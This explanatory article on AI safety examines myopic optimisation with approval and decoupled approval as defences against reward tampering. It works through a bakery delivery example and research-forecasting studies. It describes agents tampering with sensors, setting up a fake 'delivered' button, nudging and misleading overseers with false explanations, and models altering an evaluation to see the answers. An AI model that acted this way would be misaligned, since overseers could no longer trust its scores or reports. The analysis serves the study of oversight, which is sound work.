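In a second task, the researchers used an approval network that had learned to avoid tampering. All the approval-trained agents tampered in 1% to 3% of episodes, with or without decoupling, compared with 68% for ordinary RL agents. Decoupling seems to matter most when the overseer doesn't recognise tampering as bad.

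Kumar and colleagues regard REALab as a test that a method can fail but not conclusively pass, because an agent can collect every apple without knowing that the blocks exist. In several experiments, they had to move the blocks closer before the agents discovered tampering. An assistant that talks to its overseer throughout the day has far more opportunities to influence its scores than these agents had.

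### Why decoupling can't repair the reward

Kumar and colleagues distinguish secure feedback, which reaches the agent as the overseer gave it, from accurate feedback, which reflects what the designers want. Decoupling helps with security but assumes that the feedback is accurate.

Suppose the overseer scores the action $k$ by playing the task forward and adding up the observed reward. The score is then $v(s,k)+h(s,k)$, where $v$ is the true value of the action and $h$ is whatever a hack adds. The extra term in the expected update is

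$$\mathbb{E}\big[h(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]$$

This doesn't split into a product, because $h$ depends on the same action that the update reinforces. The test-writing agent might write thorough tests and ask about trivial ones. A rollout from the trivial tests ends with a program that passes them all, so the trivial tests get the higher score without any tampering, and the agent learns to write them next time.

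Farquhar and colleagues describe the loan-task rollouts, in which a frozen model made the decision, as conceptually related to decoupled approval. Those rollouts didn't stop the hidden use of nationality either.

Decoupling also limits what the overseer can observe. When the two draws differ, the agent doesn't take the action it asks about, so the overseer can't see that action's immediate result or final outcome and has to predict or simulate them. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that predicting them may be harder than judging an action the agent has taken.

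Simulating outcomes can bring the tampering back, even in Camera Dropbox, where decoupled approval seems a natural fit because blocking the camera interferes with a sensor. If the agent asks about blocking the camera and the overseer plays the game forward from there under the observed reward, the camera is blocked in the simulated game too. Both boxes can then go in, so blocking the camera gets a high score. The corruption raises the score only for the action that causes it, which is the case the proof excludes.

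## The trade-off between safety and useful new strategies

Excluding real results from the approval reward means that the agent misses some good strategies. Farquhar and colleagues describe a frontier along which developers must choose how much of an agent's capacity for "novel excellence" to give up in return for stronger evidence that its actions do good. The size of the loss depends on which new strategies the overseer would have approved without seeing their results.

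### Three kinds of new strategy

Some strategies are new to the agent but not to the overseer, who could carry them out alone. The museum curator, for example, could have worked from the dealer's English summary. Other strategies are beyond the overseer's skill, but the overseer can see why they should work once the agent proposes them, as the curator could with scanning letters in Ottoman Turkish. A third kind looks pointless or wrong until the results come in, and the curator had no idea why anyone would want the coal receipts.

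| Strategy | Constructions that can teach it |
|---|---|
| The overseer could carry it out | All six |
| The overseer can recognise it when shown | Prediction of action value, delegated prediction, simulation with the agent's policy, direct observation |
| Only results reveal it | Simulation with the agent's policy, direct observation, and delegated prediction if the forecaster foresees the result |

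Simulation with the overseer's policy doesn't fit neatly into the table. It can teach the agent a step that nobody would have predicted to be good, but only if the overseer can use that step afterwards.

AlphaGo's Move 37 shows the difference. Top players took it for a blunder, but Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place to win the game. Another strong Go program, used as the forecaster, might have given the move a high score. If a professional had played on from Move 37 many times, the average result might also have favoured it, but only if they had found a use for a stone that would matter a hundred moves later. AlphaGo could find that use if it continued the game itself. A simulator would work as well as a real match, because the rules of Go describe the game completely.

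People may be able to understand a move even if it is rare. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* reports that Move 37 had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. It gives the same figure for Move 78, which helped Lee Sedol beat the program in the fourth game. Lee found Move 78 by thinking about the position, so an overseer of similar strength might have approved of it.

### A worked example with four actions

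Suppose an agent runs deliveries for a bakery and earns its observed reward for orders that an app records as on time. It can choose one of four actions:

- Routine: send the vans on their usual routes.
- Recognisable: regroup the day's orders by neighbourhood. The overseer understands the idea but couldn't do it by hand in time.
- Opaque but good: send the vans out in an odd order, which happens to keep them clear of school traffic.
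- Hack set-up: move the app's "delivered" button to the screen that drivers use while loading. The agent can later tell the drivers to press it before they leave.

The immediate reward is the same for all four, so the approval decides which action training favours. The numbers are invented.

| | Routine | Recognisable | Opaque but good | Hack set-up | Training selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 | −0.50 | |
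| Observed reward | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.00 | |
| 1. Prediction of the overseer's completion | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | Routine |
| 2. Prediction of action value | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | Recognisable |
| 3. Delegated prediction of the observed reward | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.95 | Hack set-up |
| 4. Simulation with the overseer's policy | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Routine |
| 4, if the agent nudges the overseer | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.80 | Hack set-up |
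| 5. Simulation with the agent's policy | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.00 | Hack set-up |
| 5, if the simulator lacks the flaw | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.10 | Opaque but good |
| 6. Direct observation | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.00 | Hack set-up |

Moving from the first construction to the second raises true value by 0.15 and adds no danger here, but the agent doesn't find the best action under either one. The overseer gives low scores to both the odd order of vans and the moved button because neither seems to help. The overseer's ignorance therefore protects the bakery from the hack but also keeps it from using the best strategy.

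The best outcome in the table comes from a simulator that lacks the flaw, perhaps because it records when a van arrives instead of when a driver presses a button. This is luck, because a developer who knew about the button could have corrected the reward. The simulator might equally have left out the school traffic. The odd order would then lose its advantage, and training would select the regrouping.

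Farquhar and colleagues place delegated prediction above simulation with the overseer's policy, but in this example the simulation is safer unless the agent nudges the overseer. For instance, the agent might relabel the button "Start route", so that an overseer playing out the day tells the drivers to press it. If the nudge works with probability $p$, the approval for the hack set-up is

$$0.20\,(1-p)+0.80\,p$$

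This exceeds the 0.60 for the routine action once $p$ is above two thirds.

The result for delegated prediction depends just as much on what the overseer asks the forecaster. A forecaster who predicts true value accurately would lead training to the odd order of vans, worth 0.90. If the overseer accepts only forecasts with reasons they can follow, training may settle on the regrouping, worth 0.75. Ranking the two constructions therefore requires knowing which question the forecaster answers and how easily the agent can steer the overseer.

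The numbers also show when the danger of direct observation outweighs its benefits. Suppose the agent finds a hack in a share $h$ of its tasks and uses the opaque but good strategy in the rest. Its average true value is

$$0.90\,(1-h)-0.50\,h=0.90-1.40\,h$$

Predicting action value yields 0.75 every time, so direct observation is better only if $h$ is below about 11%. If a hack loses 5 points instead of half a point, the limit falls to about 2.5%. Farquhar and colleagues likewise say, without giving numbers, that the choice depends on how much good or harm new strategies can do and how likely training is to find them.

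### How well experts foresee what works

In the example, the overseer scored the recognisable strategy at 0.70, close to its true value of 0.75. Real overseers may be much less accurate, at least when they judge research ideas.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas for new ways of prompting language models. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. Each participant received an idea at random, spent about 100 hours on it and wrote a short paper. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from scored the papers, and the researchers compared these scores with earlier ones for the ideas alone. These are the averages for effectiveness, out of 10:

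| | Before the experiments | After the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' ideas | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| AI system's ideas | 6.00 | 4.13 |

Scores for the AI system's ideas fell significantly more after the experiments than scores for the experts' ideas did. The final difference in scores between the two groups was not statistically significant. For most measures, an idea's score before the experiments was only weakly correlated with its score afterwards. One reviewer of an untested idea wrote that it was "pretty hard to predict" and that everything depended on the experiments.

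If the early scores had served as approval, training would have favoured proposals like the AI system's, although they turned out no better. The system hadn't trained on these reviewers' scores, and an agent trained on them would probably have become even better at making its proposals sound promising.

Predicting which of two research ideas will work better is also hard. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, showed experts 45 pairs of published ideas about language models and asked which idea in each pair had done better on a set of benchmarks. Five experts judged each pair, and their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. Individual experts agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, so they shared an intuition that didn't match the results. A developer who checks an overseer's scores by asking other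 experts may therefore find that they agree with the scores even when the scores are poor.

The researchers had chosen difficult pairs, and published papers leave out most ideas that fail badly. Experts may be much better at rejecting hopeless ideas. A research idea is also a very large step, and it is far easier to predict whether a click will open the right page.

Wen and colleagues also built a forecaster by training GPT-4.1 on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs and letting it search older papers. It was right on 29 of the experts' pairs (64.4%), while the experts were right on 22. Taking only the best expert on each topic would have given 27. Those leads are only a few pairs, so the full test of 1,585 pairs, where the forecaster reached 77%, is stronger evidence. On unpublished ideas, which it couldn't have seen, its accuracy was 63.6%. Without this training, GPT-4.1 and other leading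 models of the time were near chance.

A more accurate forecaster may not be able to give reasons for its choices. GPT-4.1 reached 77% accuracy when trained only on which idea had won, but 48% when trained on its own written reasoning. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) reduced this gap in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*. Their model, with only 8 billion parameters, was right 77.1% of the time without giving reasons and 71.35% with them, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. Early attempts to train the reasoning version with RL alone produced reward hacking and incomplete reasoning, so they first trained it on examples of complete arguments.

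An overseer who insists on reasons may thus lose about six points of accuracy. That seems acceptable if the stated reasons are the real ones, but a model can learn to write a plausible argument for a choice it would have made anyway. Both forecasters also learned from benchmark scores, so if some methods exploit a flaw in a benchmark, the forecasters may learn to favour those methods, like the traders who bid up coded loan summaries.

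### Rewarding ideas by their results

Waiting for results avoids prediction errors, but it doesn't guarantee new strategies. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose ways to improve the training of other models. An automated system coded and ran an experiment for each proposal, and the measured result became the proposal's reward. Only the proposing model learned. This resembles simulation with the overseer's policy because a fixed system carried out each idea, but it used real experiments instead of a simulator.

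One task was to train a small model to solve mathematics problems within a time limit. Over 40 rounds of RL, the average accuracy from the proposals rose from 25.3% to 34.3%, with failed experiments counting as zero, but the best proposal in each round did not clearly improve. In a second task, pre-training a small language model, the proposals became more and more alike. The number that were versions of two simple ideas rose from 51 of the 128 proposals in a round at the start to 119 by the end.

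The likely reason is that complicated proposals often failed to run and so received no reward. The researchers mention promising ideas that their system couldn't implement. In the bakery, the overseer gives the regrouping only 0.40 in a simulation for the same reason, since a good idea scores badly if whoever has to finish the task can't make it work.

The researchers had more success when they searched for good ideas without training the model that proposed them. They tested a batch of proposals, showed the model the best ones and asked it for variations. Within ten rounds, the search raised accuracy on the mathematics task from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% achieved by the best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment. On the pre-training task, it cut the time needed from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, though the best human solution took 2.1 minutes.

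The winning method for mathematics dropped two standard parts of the RL algorithm and carefully tuned the rest. A specialist can understand this change even if they would not have predicted its success. A developer could therefore use results to find a strategy, ask people to examine it, and only then let the overseer approve of it in training. The search can also find hacks, because it keeps whatever scores well, so people need to check how a strategy gets its score.

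### Teaching the overseer

For this to work, people have to be able to learn from strategies they wouldn't have thought of. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* with AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that taught itself chess. They searched its neural network for concepts that affected its play but didn't appear in human games, and kept those that another AI system could learn from examples.

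Four grandmasters then solved puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Each player attempted only 12 or 16 puzzles per round, so the gains amount to five, three, two and one extra puzzles solved. The puzzles varied in difficulty and there was no comparison group, so some of the improvement may be chance. But the players' comments suggest that they did learn something. One grandmaster, for example, called AlphaZero's plan to advance a pawn in front of its own king "not natural" but could follow the reasons for it.

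The lessons didn't always work. One player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed it in a later puzzle on the same concept. Others mentioned the right move in their notes but played something else. The researchers also selected concepts that were easy to teach, so the study can't show how much of AlphaZero's play people could learn to understand.

Overseers can therefore learn to recognise strategies that were once opaque, and one who has studied Move 37 might approve of a similar move. But a puzzle answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice. This is reasonable in chess, where AlphaZero is much stronger than any person and winning is the actual goal. In the loan task, the same kind of lesson would teach overseers that warm summaries lead to good decisions, so they would learn to approve of the hack. Overseers need some reason other than success to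 trust a strategy.

In the online discussion of MONA, one participant proposed also training the overseer on results, while the agent continued to learn only from the overseer's approval. An AI overseer could then learn to approve good ideas that it would once have rejected. But with enough of this training, it would learn to approve whatever earns the most reward, and MONA's protection would disappear. Less training would lead to something in between, but it is hard to say where.

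### Letting the agent explain

An easier way to teach the overseer is to let the agent explain each step before the overseer scores it. The bakery's agent could say that the odd order keeps the vans away from schools at closing time, and the overseer could check this against a map and a timetable. If the score for the odd order rises from 0.20 to 0.85, the agent selects the best of the four actions under prediction of action value. The explanation doesn't reveal what the action led to, so approval still doesn't depend on outcomes.

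A false explanation can get the same score. Suppose the agent falsely claims that the moved button will save drivers ten seconds at every stop, and the overseer raises its score to 0.90. Training then reinforces both the false claim and the set-up for the hack.

However, short-sighted training gives the agent no special reason to argue for the button. Later rewards from the hack don't count towards this step, so a persuasive argument for the button earns no more than an equally persuasive argument for repainting the vans. An agent that learns to persuade is therefore more likely to take impressive but useless steps than to prepare for a hack. If approval depended on results, the button would get the highest score without any argument.

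Several findings suggest that overseers are easy to persuade. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports that AI judges passed many failed attempts by web agents when the agents' stated reasoning was changed but the actions and screenshots they saw were not. Human experts also made mistakes in Wen and colleagues' study, often choosing the more mathematical idea in pairs where it had done worse.

Evaluators can also approve a proposal because its explanation includes a step that is later dropped. In the study by Si and colleagues, one of the AI system's proposals excited a reviewer because it included ratings by native speakers of several languages. The participant who carried it out used an AI model's ratings instead, to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the paper for lacking human judgement. In total, participants replaced a planned human evaluation this way in six of the AI system's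 ideas and none of the experts'. Leaving out those six didn't change the study's conclusions.

Promises are a particular problem for MONA because breaking one at a later step doesn't reduce the agent's reward for making it. The overseer could give credit only for claims they can check immediately, but this removes some of the benefit of explanations, since the value of many good first steps depends on what the agent does next. The overseer could also judge promises by the agent's record of keeping them. Approval would then depend partly on past results, but knowing that an agent rarely finishes what it proposes is much less dangerous than knowing which proposals earned the most reward.

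### Choosing a construction for the task

With the bakery's numbers, direct observation was worthwhile only if the agent found a hack in fewer than about 11% of its tasks. In Go, that share is close to zero because the rules define a win. The same is largely true of formal proof, where a computer checks every line and a theorem holds even if nobody understands the proof. AlphaProof combines language models with AlphaZero's methods to prove formal statements, and Hassabis calls it the most direct descendant of AlphaGo. He also says the coding agent AlphaEvolve had its own Move 37 moment when it found a new way to multiply matrices, and algebra can confirm that such a method works.

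Ordinary RL is the sensible choice for tasks like these, because approval based on human predictions would discard good strategies and add very little safety. Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, but they can do this by reading the statement, however long the proof is.

Even a game can have unwritten rules. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of StarCraft, a strategy video game. Winning is fairly well defined, but the designers may assume a limit on how many actions a player takes per minute. A program that wins by acting faster than any person could has earned its reward, but may not have done what the designers wanted.

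AI research is a harder case because its results are easy to measure but can be faked. While setting up the pre-training task, Si and colleagues found several times that models had changed the small language model to give it access to the words it was supposed to predict. The researchers wrote a new evaluation that revealed one word at a time, and blocked the models from accessing other evaluation code. Rewarding results is reasonable here as long as developers can spot such tricks and failures have minor consequences. Developers should also retest the winning ideas at a larger scale, since an improvement to a small model may not carry over.

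For tasks such as giving advice or running a business, the results may be misleading, and a bad strategy can do harm before anyone notices. Predicting an action's value is usually a better choice for these tasks, with explanations if the overseer can check them. If even one disguised failure would be unacceptable, the overseer can instead predict their own completion and accept a less inventive agent.

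Farquhar and colleagues consider MONA most valuable when outcomes are hard to evaluate and developers don't trust their ability to judge the agent's intermediate steps. The second condition presumably refers to the steps an ordinary RL agent would take, since MONA itself relies on people judging steps. A MONA agent has less reason to take steps that its overseer can't follow, so its steps should be easier to judge.

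Many tasks contain both kinds of work. For example, a developer who has thorough hidden tests for a program can reward the agent for how the program performs on them, while an overseer scores the agent's own tests by prediction. This works only if the program's results don't count towards the score for writing the tests.

Developers can also reward an agent for observed results while limiting what it may do. Farquhar and colleagues mention agents that manage data-centre workloads, which developers can leave free to act within a safe range. The bakery could similarly reward its agent for punctual deliveries but bar it from editing the app. Under direct observation, the odd order of vans, worth 0.90, would then earn the highest reward. However, somebody has to foresee that the agent could cheat by editing the app, and most real tasks have too many ways to cheat for anyone to list them all.
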